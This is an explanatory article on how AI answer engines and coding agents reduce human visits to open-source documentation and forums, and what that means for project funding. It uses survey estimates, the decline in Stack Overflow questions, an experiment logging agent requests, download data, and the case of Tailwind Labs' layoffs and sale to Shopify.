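# AI answer engines and the funding of critical open-source software

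## How are open-source projects paid for, and where does documentation come in?

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code without payment. Programming languages, web frameworks, databases and encryption libraries are often open source, and almost all commercial software now contains open-source code. A project's maintainers review proposed changes, fix faults and publish releases, some as a job and some in their spare time. They cannot charge for use of the code, so those who need an income from it have had to earn it indirectly, often through the project's documentation. Developers who visited the website to find out how something worked would also see an advertisement, a sponsor's logo or a product for sale.

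AI systems now answer many of the questions that used to bring developers to a project's documentation. Answer engines respond directly, so users don't need to visit the source. Coding agents also write and run code and choose components with little human involvement. How much this harms open-source funding depends on which projects relied on income from visitors. Some did, but much of the software that others depend on most mostly never did, so the two cases need separate treatment.

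Maintainers cannot simply bill users because of the licence. *The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) sets ten conditions, including that the licence may not require a royalty or stop anyone from using the program in a business. Maintainers may sell copies, but every buyer may give further copies away, so the price of the code itself tends to zero. A licence that lets people read the code but restricts commercial use is called "source-available" and does not meet the definition.

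### Packages and dependencies

A developer building a small web shop might import ten packages, which are published units of reusable code. One might handle logins, another dates, another payments. The developer gets them from a registry, such as npm for JavaScript, which describes itself as a database of packages, each made up of software and metadata. PyPI does the same job for Python and Maven Central for Java. The ten packages are the shop's direct dependencies. Most of them depend on other packages, which depend on others in turn. The installer fetches them all, and the developer may never learn the names of the packages beyond the first ten.

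The number of additional packages depends on the language. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) describes a Java project that declares eight packages and ends up with 127; one of the eight, a starter kit for web applications, brings in 47. Arafat also took 50 popular projects from each of ten registries and divided each project's indirect dependencies by its direct ones. The ratio averaged 24.7 for Maven, 4.3 for npm and 1.5 for PyPI. At those rates, the shop's ten packages would pull in about 247 others in Java, 43 in JavaScript and 15 in Python. The first two numbers are high for a typical project because a few extreme cases, including a Java project with a ratio near 200, raise the averages. Dividing the average number of indirect dependencies by the average number of direct ones instead gives roughly 139 additional packages in Java and 17 in JavaScript.

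Black Duck, a company that audits code for security and licensing problems, found open source in 98% of the 947 commercial codebases it examined between November 2024 and October 2025. The average application contained 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier, according to Black Duck's *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026). Black Duck's *The OSSRA report* puts the 2015 figure at 105. The codebases belong to Black Duck's customers, and many were audited because someone was buying the company, so they are not a random sample of the world's software, but the upward trend is hard to doubt.

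### Who pays, and whether they need to visit

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, distinguish two ways of using a package. In direct use, a person reads the documentation, visits the website and perhaps comes across something the developer sells. In AI-mediated use, the person works through an assistant and may not know which packages the software contains. The economists call the second way "vibe coding", a term for building software by telling an agent what is wanted, often without reading the code. Their distinction gives a simple test for each source of support, which is whether the money would still arrive if no human ever opened the project's pages.

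Some open-source projects give away the core software and sell add-ons, such as ready-made components, templates or advanced features. Users usually learn about these add-ons from the free documentation, an arrangement known as the documentation funnel. Tailwind Labs, which makes a popular framework for styling web pages, depended on it.

Advertising income depends even more plainly on visits. Read the Docs, a service that hosts documentation for open-source projects, gets most of its income from advertisements shown beside the text. Before it ran advertisements, volunteers with day jobs carried pagers in case the site went down. According to its sister business EthicalAds, the advertising income paid for a small full-time team. In *Advertising update and open sourcing our ad server* (2019), EthicalAds invited other projects to share the revenue if their documentation drew at least 100,000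 page views a month.

Consulting income is less closely tied to documentation. Koren and colleagues trace consulting leads to documentation and community interaction. For example, a company's engineer asks a hard question in public, a maintainer answers it well, and the company hires the maintainer as a consultant. Old clients and word of mouth can keep a consultant busy for years without such leads, but consultants still need a way to find new clients.

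One kind of sponsorship is small payments from individuals and firms to people whose work they value. The most visible channel is GitHub, the site where a large share of open-source projects keep their code and bug reports. GitHub Sponsors opened in May 2019 and takes monthly or one-off payments. Mitchell (2026) reports in *GitHub Sponsors tops USD $100 million for open source* that the total has passed $100 million, with more than 70,000 recipients and 280,000 sponsors. Spread evenly, that is about $1,400 per recipient over seven years, or $200 a year. Sponsors need to have heard of a maintainer, but not necessarily through the documentation. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) cites earlier research in which mentions on Twitter increased sponsorship, and GitHub's *$100 million for open source* points would-be sponsors to a page that shows which maintainers they already depend on. Because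 that page is based on the software a person has installed, it could in principle still lead people to sponsor maintainers even if nobody read the documentation.

The other kind of sponsorship is closer to advertising. Django, a web framework for Python, shows its highest-paying sponsors on its documentation pages. In a Django forum thread, *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??*, one participant feared that a fall in readers would ruin the pitch to marketing departments. Another looked at the seven largest sponsors and was less worried. Several sold nothing to developers, and only three used links that could identify Django as the source of a click; the rest perhaps wanted goodwill among engineers, or to give something back. Someone proposed printing a "sponsored by" line in the terminal whenever a developer starts a project, but the developer may not see it if a coding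 agent starts the project. Nobody in the thread had traffic figures for Django's site or a survey of what its sponsors wanted, so the disagreement was not resolved.

Companies can sell hosted and enterprise versions of open-source software to customers who don't read the documentation. They give the software away and charge to run it or to support it under contract. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) offers Next.js as the model. The web framework is free, and its developer, Vercel, makes its money from hosting. An AI agent can lead a user to such a service as well as a web page can. Bleasel cites a report that AI tools create over 60% of new databases at Supabase, an open-source database company. Large firms buy through procurement departments. Koren and colleagues quote a market estimate that large enterprises made up more than 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022,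 while individuals and small teams, who may use just as much, reach a paid product mainly through community channels.

Employers' contributions of staff time don't depend on visits to a project's documentation. A company that relies on a database or an operating system lets its engineers work on it during paid hours because it wants faults fixed and its preferred features included. Sometimes a company takes on the whole team. Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that by its creator's account "makes $0 in revenue", and OpenAI announced a deal to buy Astral, which makes tools for Python. Either company could have copied the code for free, as Bleasel observes, so they were paying for the people. Grants from foundations and governments don't depend on page views either, although an unknown applicant starts at a disadvantage.

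Reputation isn't income, but it helps maintainers get jobs, and for some it is the main reward. Downloads keep rising when AI agents install the software. Stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and thanks in forums may not keep pace, because they come mostly from people who know which software they are using.

### Visibility and dependence

Half of these channels work only if a project's users know about it. Web developers know the name of the framework they work in, read its manual, argue about it and watch talks on it. A compression library several layers down in the same application may matter as much, since the application fails without it, but its maintainers have no one to sell to because other packages call it and hardly anyone looks it up.

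A package can appear often in other packages' dependencies without being well known. *PyPitfall* (2025) traced the dependencies of 378,573 Python packages on PyPI and counted how often each package appeared in the resulting trees. Setuptools, a standard tool for packaging Python code, came first with 7.3 million appearances. Zope.interface, a library for defining interfaces between parts of a program, came second with 2.5 million, though many working Python programmers could not describe it. The counts exceed the number of packages studied, so they include repeats, and they measure how often a package recurs in the trees rather than how many projects would break without it.

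Few open-source projects attract attention and few are used by other projects, so it is easy to confuse the two groups. Koren and colleagues report that of about 125 million repositories on GitHub, 10.32 million have ever received a star. They find only 392,828 projects that have ever been a dependency of another. Some projects rank high on both measures. OpenSSL, an encryption library, secured millions of web servers before 2014, when its Heartbleed flaw made company boards aware of the risks of open source.

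Critical open-source infrastructure consists of components that so much other software depends on that their failure would do wide damage. A few of these components are well known and have something to sell. Most, like the compression library, have no sales to lose when fewer people read their documentation. The risk for them is that employers, grant-givers and volunteers will stop supplying money and time.

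### How much money there is

*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024), a working paper by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, gives the best-known estimate of what open source is worth. It estimates that writing the most widely used open-source code once from scratch would cost $4.15 billion, using a standard formula that converts a program's size into programmers' labour, priced at market wages. If every firm that uses a package had to recreate it for itself, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, within a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. To measure use, the economists combined a census of open source built into the software that companies sell with a survey of the components in companies' websites, according to the Open Logistics Foundation. About 3,000 programmers accounted for 96% of the $8.8 trillion.

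The $8.8 trillion figure is widely quoted, often without its premise that each firm would have to write its own replacements for the open-source software it uses. *Questioning the value of open source software* explains the companion claim that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. The multiple comes from adding the $8.8 trillion to the $3.4 trillion firms already spend and comparing the total with current spending. But without open source, a few vendors would write a web server and sell it to everybody, for far less than it would cost every firm to write its own. The $8.8 trillion is better read as a measure of how much duplicated work open source makes unnecessary than as a sum that anyone could collect.

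The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024) estimates that organisations contribute much less, $7.7 billion a year. GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers ran the underlying survey between June and October 2024 and received 501 responses, 159 of them detailed enough to value. Those 159 organisations contributed $1.7 billion a year, 86% of it as employees' working time. One respondent accounted for $622 million of the total, so multiplying the average contribution by the number of contributing organisations would have given over $225 billion. The researchers instead assumed that contributions are distributed across organisations in the same way as the code changes employees publish on GitHub from company email addresses. They counted 21,399 organisations with at least five such changes a year and valued an hour of work at $45. Other plausible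 assumptions gave estimates from $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion. Fewer than a third of the surveyed organisations require staff to use a company address, so the count probably misses some contributors.

Cash is the smaller part of open-source funding, and little of it goes directly to maintainers. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) reports that, of the $162 million in payments that respondents could break down, 57% went to contractors, 37% to foundations, projects and communities, and 4%, or about $6.5 million, to maintainers. GitHub Sponsors has averaged about $14 million a year since 2019, which is also small compared with the $7.7 billion total.

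The survey measured what organisations give. It left out volunteers' unpaid work and the income that projects earn from sales, which is the income most at risk from answer engines. No comparable total exists for sales income. A newer report, *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution* (Boysel and Lawson, 2026), covers only the 100 largest contributing organisations, which invested $3.9 billion in key projects between 2018 and 2025, or roughly half a billion a year. The report's economic model puts the benefits they received at $23.2 billion. The Linux Foundation published the report and has members to recruit, so the benefits should be treated with more caution than the investment. For organisations as a whole, $7.7 billion is still the figure to use.

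### How an assistant comes to answer from documentation

An assistant can draw on a project's documentation in two ways, the first of which is training. A company that builds language models collects a vast amount of public text, including manuals, forum answers and code, and adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the model predicts that text well. The model can then explain a function or write a working configuration file without contacting the project's website. A page collected once can contribute to any number of answers, none of which the project's server records.

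Software changes after a model's training cut-off date, so assistants also use live retrieval, in which the system finds the relevant page and gives its text to the model to use in the answer. Mintlify, a company that hosts documentation, describes Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code fetching a project's reference pages while it writes or repairs code. With retrieval, the server does log a request, but the user sees the answer or the finished code, not the page with the sponsor's logo and the link to the paid version. Some assistants link to their source, and some users follow the link.

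Retrieval by AI agents also makes traffic statistics harder to interpret. GitBook, another documentation company, reported that agents made 51.8% of purposeful reads on the sites it hosts in one week of spring 2026 (GitBook, 2026). *The state of docs traffic* (Yang, 2026) put agents' share of traffic on Mintlify's sites at 66% by July. A project that counts requests without separating people from programs may therefore record heavy traffic while fewer people read its documentation.

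Coding agents can also install the package. Black Duck notes that assistants tend to suggest popular, established libraries, which appear most often in their training data, so a well-documented project may gain users. Each installation raises the registry's download count, even if the person who asked for the software doesn't know which package was installed.

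## How much human attention have AI assistants taken from documentation and forums?

The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers ask and answer questions. Anyone can count its posts, whereas people who run documentation sites usually keep their visitor logs private. Stack Overflow does not pay maintainers, but asking about a package there is a form of direct use, because the person has a problem with the package, knows its name and asks other people for help.

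Stack Overflow was already losing questions when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, compared the site with forums that ChatGPT should have affected much less: its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable.

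The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow. If posts fell by 20% on Stack Overflow and by 5% on the comparison sites, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be a fall of about 15 points. The method assumes that, without ChatGPT, posting would have followed parallel trends on all the sites. The 2023 version of the study estimated a 16% fall in weekly posts this way. The 2024 version put the fall at about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to Koren and colleagues.

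The true effect may have been larger, because some Russian and Chinese programmers got round the restrictions, which would have reduced activity on the comparison sites too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that ChatGPT replaced Stack Overflow more readily for programming languages with more training data. By the same logic, a popular framework with thorough documentation stands to lose more questions than an obscure one.

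### Stack Overflow in 2026

The decline continued after the 25% fall. The German site KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports 969 new questions in September 2026, compared with 109,120 in the month of ChatGPT's release. The figures come from a public tool for querying Stack Overflow's database. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* describes the query, which counts questions, not answers, by the month users posted them.

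| Month | New questions | Change since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | |
| November 2022 | 109,120 | |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | −84% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | −96% |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | −99% |
| September 2026 | 969 | −99% |

The count leaves out deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real decline is probably steeper, as KIberblick notes. The decline has also sped up. Monthly questions fell by 77% between December 2024 and December 2025, then by another 77% in the next nine months.

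Some of the decline is unrelated to AI. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, stresses that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014. Monthly questions fell by 47% from the peak to November 2022, or about 7% a year. At that pace, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026, so the older trend accounts for only a small part of the decline after 2022.

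AI assistants are the obvious explanation for most of the rest. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. However, the 25% estimate covers only the first six months, and a similar comparison would be harder now that capable assistants are available almost everywhere.

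A forum's decline can also reinforce itself, because when experts leave, questions go unanswered for longer and fewer people ask them. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that users with high reputation scores were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). So AI may have caused some of the fall indirectly, by driving away the people who used to answer.

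In October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community objected to reports of the site's death, arguing that the knowledge has not disappeared but that people now reach it differently, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the monthly count does cover only people who write questions. Most common questions already have an answer on the site, and people could read those answers for years without posting anything. How people reach the knowledge still matters to a maintainer, though, because an assistant may leave out the link to the project.

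### What reaches a documentation server

Documentation may have lost a smaller share of its readers than Stack Overflow has lost of its questions. Tailwind's creator reported that traffic to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, while Stack Overflow lost about 96% of its questions over roughly the same period. That difference would make sense, since people turn to a forum when they are stuck but open documentation for many other reasons, such as checking an option or deciding whether to adopt a package. But Tailwind is a single project, and the accuracy of any traffic figure depends on how well human visits are separated from automated ones.

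Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, recorded what a web server receives when an AI system fetches documentation. Borysenko, who works at Cisco, built a small public documentation site and gave nine coding agents and six chat assistants the same instruction to get the developer documentation from its address. Each tool had three trials in February and March 2026, and the server logged every request.

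Nine of the fifteen tools made one request per instruction and four made two. The coding agent Junie made three, and another, Cline, made four. Some of these requests didn't fetch documentation, because two agents first checked that the page existed and two chat assistants looked at robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what automated visitors may fetch. None of the fifteen requested llms.txt, a proposed file that presents a website's content in a form that language models can easily use, although the test site had one.

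An agent collects the documentation text in one go. A person with the same task might open the start page, follow a link to the reference section, search for a function and come back the next day, with a chance each time to notice a paid product.

Agents are sometimes hard to tell from people. Each request includes a user agent, a short text that identifies the software making the request. Most chat assistants sent their own names, so a project can find ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity in its logs. Only two of the nine coding agents, Aider and GitHub Copilot, identified themselves as clearly. Claude Code, Cline and Junie sent the names of general-purpose tools that many scripts also use, and OpenCode looked like the Chrome browser.

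Another clue is that OpenCode's requests lacked the extra information Chrome normally sends about how a request arose. Each tool also behaved identically in all three trials, so a project could write rules to recognise it. Borysenko tested particular versions of the software, and an update can change any of these details, so the rules would need regular revision.

Projects can also count visits in two ways, and agents affect each differently. A server log records every request. Analytics services usually rely on JavaScript that runs in the visitor's browser and reports page views, clicks and scrolling. Six of the nine coding agents used simple download tools that never run JavaScript, so their visits appear in the server log but not in JavaScript-based analytics. Aider and OpenCode load pages in a real browser without a visible window, and may show up as visitors who leave after one page.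 A project's traffic could therefore rise in its server log while falling in its analytics.

Suppose people made 10,000 visits a month to a documentation site in 2022 and automated programs made 1,000. By 2026, people make 6,000 and programs make 9,000. Total traffic has risen by more than a third, from 11,000 to 15,000, while human visits have fallen by 40%. A maintainer who looked only at the total would think interest was growing, and an advertiser who paid by the total would pay mostly for automated visits.

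For the same reason, a large agent share of traffic doesn't prove that people have left. If a site had 100 human visits before and still has 100 now, 194 new agent visits would produce Mintlify's figure of 66%. Readers could tell whether people have left only if the host published the number of human visits over time.

Even a perfect count of requests would miss the answers that models give from what they learned in training. When users follow a link from an assistant to the documentation, site owners can often see that they came from an address such as chatgpt.com or perplexity.ai. But Borysenko notes that assistants strip the tracking tags that site owners add to links to record which page or campaign brought a visitor.

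The experiment can't show how often agents read documentation in everyday work, because each tool received the address and an instruction to fetch it. In practice an agent may write the code from what it learned in training, without fetching anything. Borysenko also used a single site that needed no login and no JavaScript, and tested only tools that were free, open source or available on trial.

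### Downloads and engagement

If assistants install software for people who would otherwise have read about it, downloads should rise as visits fall. *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on downloads. It concerns GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. Copilot fully supported Python but not R, a language popular in statistics. In October 2021, the number of people with access rose from fewer than 5,000 to about 100,000 within a month.

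Over 36 months, Batikas compared the Python and R sides of 1,351 packages available in both languages' registries. Because the same packages appear on both sides, differences in their quality or purpose cannot easily explain the result. The estimate measures the effect of having Copilot available, whether or not a programmer used it. Some R programmers also used Copilot, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

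Copilot's availability raised downloads by 10.3% on average and forks (copies of a project's code that GitHub users make, often to change it) by 2.6%. But the number of other projects that newly declared the package as a dependency did not measurably rise on average. Only the quarter of packages that already had the most dependents saw an increase, of 0.22 new dependents a month, or about one every five months. Batikas also had models similar to Copilot complete the lines in which a program names the packages it needs, and the models suggested packages from that top quarter 2.33 times as often.

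These results only partly fit the idea that use grows while engagement shrinks, because forking, a modest form of engagement, increased. However, a programmer who accepted Copilot's suggestions in 2022 still saw the package's name and might have looked it up. A coding agent can add a package without anyone reading the line, so its effect on engagement could be quite different. Gaining dependents is only partly good for deeply embedded infrastructure, since a project with nothing to sell takes on more responsibility without more income.

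Press coverage of work by Koren and colleagues describes a more direct test. In experiments with six coding models, packages that the models often recommended reportedly gained many downloads but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. The January 2026 version of *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* does not include these experiments. The press account gives no estimates and does not explain how the economists separated the effect of a recommendation from a package's existing popularity, which might have increased downloads anyway. Until these details are available, the result is mainly a reason to look further.

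The January version includes a chart for Tailwind CSS, the company's framework, in which weekly npm downloads rise while the number of Stack Overflow questions about the framework falls. The chart shows that use and public discussion no longer move together. It can't show whether Tailwind's users became less engaged than anyone else's, because Stack Overflow questions were declining on almost every subject at the time.

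Downloads have grown especially fast for scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. In *Data deep dive #1*, Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne report that developers and their machines downloaded it more than 2 billion times in a year, 93% more than in the year before. Both work with Probabl, a company closely tied to scikit-learn, and they suspect that AI agents are behind the growth.

Two billion downloads represent far fewer than two billion users, because the registry counts installations and automated builds perform a great many of them. Software teams commonly have a server test every change to their code. For each test, the server sets up a new environment and installs all the packages the program needs. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a day and tests each one on four versions of Python. Unless the server keeps its own copy of scikit-learn, the team will download the library 80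 times a day, or about 20,000 times in a working year, without the library gaining a new user. Registries can also inflate the figures by counting requests for information about a package as downloads.

Coding agents may well increase the number of automated builds. An agent that makes five times as many changes as a person could trigger five times as many rounds of testing, each with its own installations. Downloads would then rise sharply even if the same people were building the same products. The increase would reflect AI use, but it would be weak evidence of how many people had started using the project and no evidence of how many had stopped reading its documentation.

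To test their suspicion, Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne looked at 40 popular Python libraries for data science. Downloads grew by an average of 2.4% a month in the 16 months before Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, and by 5.4% a month in the 16 months after. Over a year, those rates compound to about 33% and 88%. Growth sped up in all four categories of library, though not in every library. XGBoost, another machine-learning tool, grew more slowly than before.

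They then compared the libraries' weekly downloads with those of the packages that programmers use to connect their software to AI companies' models. The package downloads were a substitute for data on coding-agent use, which has no continuous public record. After they removed long-term trends, the average correlation for ten well-known libraries rose from 0.22 in the period after ChatGPT's release to 0.33 after the arrival of Claude Code. Across all 40 libraries, 96 of the 200 correlations in the later period were statistically significant.

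As they acknowledge, this does not prove that agents caused the growth. Programmers use the connecting packages for many purposes other than coding agents. Automated builds alone could also produce a correlation, since a build that needs both packages downloads both, and downloads of both fall in a quiet holiday week. Growth changed strikingly after February 2025, but so did other things in those 16 months, including the amount of AI software that people were building with these libraries.

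### The missing count of human readers

For a project that sells something through its documentation, the most important number is how many people open the pages. None of the studies above measures this across a representative sample of projects. The public examples are likely to be unusual, because a company whose traffic and sales have collapsed has more reason to discuss its figures than a project with steady readership, so averaging the known cases would probably exaggerate the decline.

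A better study would sample packages at random from a registry, with enough at each level of use to include both famous frameworks and obscure libraries. It would count human visits from well before November 2022 and use the same rules to exclude automated traffic throughout. Companies and charities that host documentation for many projects could do this more easily than outside researchers because they already have the logs. They would need to report the number of human visits, not only the share of visits made by agents.

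The logs would still exclude people who never visit the site. A developer may read an AI-written summary above the search results and stop there, in which case the project's server records nothing. Measuring that loss requires data from the search engine or from volunteers who let researchers record their browsing, ideally with summaries switched on for some users at random and off for others. Simply comparing searches that produced a summary with searches that didn't would be weaker evidence, because search engines may show summaries mainly for simple questions, which people can answer without clicking on anything.

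The same percentage fall in readers would also affect projects differently. A framework that loses 40% of a million monthly readers has 400,000 fewer chances to show someone its paid product. A compression library deep in the dependency tree might lose 40% of its 200 readers without losing any income, though it might also lose the few who would have reported a bug.

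## What happened to Tailwind Labs?

Tailwind Labs is the best-documented case of a company that lost readers and income while use of its software grew. It makes Tailwind CSS, a free framework for styling web pages with CSS, the language that sets their colours, spacing and layout. Developers traditionally write CSS in separate files, but with Tailwind they put short class names directly in the page. In a 2025 survey, 51% of respondents used Tailwind, more than any other framework of its kind, according to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* (2026).

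Some of the class names are hard to guess. The one that sets line height, for example, begins with "leading", a printers' term. One user on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, knew CSS well but still had to keep looking such names up. Developers therefore kept returning to the documentation, where they saw what the company sold. Gooding (2026), in *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*, quotes Adam Wathan, Tailwind's creator and the company's chief executive, calling the documentation "our entire distribution".

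Tailwind Labs' main product was Tailwind UI, a collection of ready-made page components and whole-site templates. An individual paid $299 once, and a team of up to 25 paid $979. The price included all future components and templates. When the company renamed the product, Wathan promised in *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus* that the price and the lifetime access would stay the same. Sales passed $2 million a year by 2020, according to PPC Land, and the company grew to eight people.

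### January 2026

In November 2025, a developer offered to add an llms.txt file to Tailwind's documentation site to make the text easier for AI systems to read. Wathan did not act on the request. He told the software consultancy Tighten, in its *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, that he thought the feature would be good for users but bad for the business, because it would give people another reason not to visit the site.

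Over the Christmas break he made a proper financial forecast. Monthly revenue was falling by about $15,000 each month, he said in Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, and within about six months the company would be unable to pay its staff. The decline had been so gradual that he kept assuming it had ended. The company had no investor money to fall back on, and he wanted to make cuts while it could still afford good severance. On 6 January 2026 it laid off three of its four engineers. Three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*.

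The next day, after someone complained about the delay, Wathan closed the llms.txt request and explained why. In the comment, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he blamed the "brutal impact" of AI. Traffic to the documentation was down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever.

His objection to the file made commercial sense, because the proposed text didn't mention the paid products. But refusing it probably kept few readers on Tailwind's site. As Gooding points out, language models could already read the documentation through ordinary web crawling. None of the fifteen tools in Borysenko's experiment requested the llms.txt file on the test site.

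### Sponsors, then Shopify

Wathan's comment spread widely, and companies that had ignored his earlier requests for sponsorship now offered it. Vercel, Google's AI Studio team and Lovable, whose AI tool builds websites with Tailwind, all announced their support on 8 January, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. Sponsorships cost between $500 and $5,000 a month, and judging by its sponsor page, the company was already receiving about $1 million a year. By March, Wathan told Startups for the Rest of Us, sponsorship covered all the company's expenses, which were much lower after the layoffs.

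He doubted that the money would last. He told Tighten that sponsoring Tailwind had been good publicity in January, but that a company short of cash might cut that sort of spending first. Judging by their endorsements on Tailwind Labs' *Partners* page, sponsors wanted different things. The founder of Resend valued having its name on a homepage that developers visit, which is worth less if fewer of them do. A Vercel executive valued being able to contact the Tailwind team directly when something broke, which is closer to a support contract and doesn't depend on traffic.

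Wathan (2026) announced the sale of Tailwind Labs to Shopify on 9 September 2026, in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, already used Tailwind heavily and sponsored it. Neither side disclosed the price. Tailwind CSS and the company's other projects remain open source under the MIT licence, and the team continues to maintain them. Existing customers keep their access to the paid products, but the company has stopped accepting new customers. Wathan did not mention the three engineers who lost their jobs in January.

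Sponsors had been covering the bills for months before the sale, so it doesn't look like a last-minute rescue. Wathan said he wanted to give the framework a stable home and develop it alongside a large commercial product. In effect, Tailwind has replaced product sales with income that doesn't depend on usage, because Shopify now supports the maintainers whether or not anyone reads the documentation. However, the project now depends on one company's priorities. If Shopify lost interest, the licence would let others continue from the existing code, but they would have to find their own funding.

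### How much of the loss can missing visits explain?

The falls in traffic and revenue are comparable only if they cover the same period, and both cover roughly three years. In his January comment, Wathan dated the traffic fall from early 2023 but gave no starting date for the revenue fall. He said in later interviews that revenue had peaked at the beginning of 2023 and declined steadily since.

If visits and revenue in early 2023 are both set to 100, then by January 2026 visits had fallen to 60 and revenue to 20, so each visit brought in a third of what it had before. The share of the lost revenue that missing visits explain depends on which change is counted first. If the fall in visits is counted first, at the original revenue per visit, it accounts for 40 of the 80 lost points. If the fall in revenue per visit is counted first, it accounts for 67 points and leaves 13 for the missing visits.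 On these figures, missing visits account for between a sixth and a half of the lost revenue.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. In March, the interviewer Rob Walling recalled a 70% fall in revenue, and Wathan did not correct him. Automated visits affect the result more than the revenue figure does, because programs don't buy templates. The table shows revenue per human visit under different assumptions, with early 2023 set at 100 and assumed to have no automated visits.

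| Assumption about January 2026 | Human visits | Revenue | Revenue per human visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wathan's figures, all visits human | 60 | 20 | 33 |
| Revenue down 70% instead of 80% | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| One third of visits automated | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Two thirds of visits automated | 20 | 20 | 100 |

In the last row, the loss of human readers explains the whole fall in revenue. This is plausible, since Mintlify put agents' share of traffic on its own sites at 66% in July 2026. But if Wathan took his figure from a JavaScript-based analytics service, it already excludes most coding agents. He has not said publicly how he counted visits, so missing visits probably explain only part of the loss.

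Even a correct count of people could mislead, because the developers who stopped visiting may have been the most likely to buy. Newcomers building a first website might now ask an assistant for everything, while experienced users who bought a licence years ago still visit to check a class name. Revenue per visit would then fall even if newcomers were still as willing to buy. If the 80% fall covers all the company's revenue, including the roughly $1 million a year from sponsors, then product sales must have fallen by even more, which shifts the estimate in the opposite direction.

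Wathan also said that Tailwind had become about three times as popular since traffic peaked. If visits had grown at the same rate, there would have been 300 for every 100 at the peak, instead of 60, so the company may have missed far more potential readers than the 40% drop suggests. It is impossible to say how many, because automated builds inflate download counts and some of the new users use Tailwind only because an AI agent chose it.

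### Agents, free rivals and lifetime licences

Wathan has said that AI is a big part of the story but not necessarily all of it. He told Tighten that fewer people discovered the products and, separately, that people who needed a component increasingly asked an AI tool to make one. In *AI is a business model stress test*, Buytaert explains that components were so exposed because AI makes anything a person can fully specify cheap to produce, and a page component is only code. He considers hosting safer because someone has to keep a service running after the code exists. Buytaert's company sells hosting, so he has an interest in the distinction, but it fits what Tailwind sold.

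Free component libraries were another problem. The best known, shadcn/ui, is built on Tailwind CSS, so the company's free framework helped a competitor to its paid product. One former customer on Hacker News blamed shadcn/ui more than AI. Once developers could pull free components directly into a project, they had little reason to copy and adapt paid ones. Other customers complained that the paid components were awkward to integrate or that the company neglected them. These are individual opinions, but Wathan agreed that the company faced less free competition when sales peaked.

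The licences were also a problem. Joost, who bought several, argues in *The Tailwind paradox* that lifetime pricing was bound to fail in a finite market. Each customer pays once, but the company has to keep improving the product indefinitely. At $299 per licence, the company would need nearly 6,700 new buyers a year to bring in $2 million. Wathan recalled in March 2026 that developers were still switching to Tailwind from other tools in early 2023, but said everyone now seemed to have heard of it.

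Saturation alone could have cut revenue per visit to a third only if the share of visitors who might still buy had shrunk by about 31% a year for three years. That is a steep decline for a framework that was still attracting new users. Saturation probably contributed, but it is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Revenue began to fall in early 2023, when assistants could answer questions and suggest lines of code but were much worse at producing a finished page. Anthropic did not preview Claude Code until February 2025, so agents that build whole components can't have caused the first two years of decline. Saturation, free rivals and the early chatbots are more likely causes for that period. Wathan's figure of $15,000 a month also suggests a steady fall rather than a sudden one, although a constant loss in dollars is a growing percentage of what remains. Monthly sales figures would show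 whether the decline sped up in 2025, but the company has not published them.

### A lost audience or lost demand

A company can lose sales because people no longer hear about its product or because they no longer want it. If Tailwind's only problem had been that fewer people heard about its product, it could have tried other ways to reach customers. Interviewees in LeadDev's *What Tailwind teaches us about open source in the age of AI* (2026) suggested conferences, videos and a sales team. A mention of the paid product in an AI assistant's answer might also have helped. None of this would do much to persuade a developer who knows about the product and prefers what an agent can make in a few minutes.

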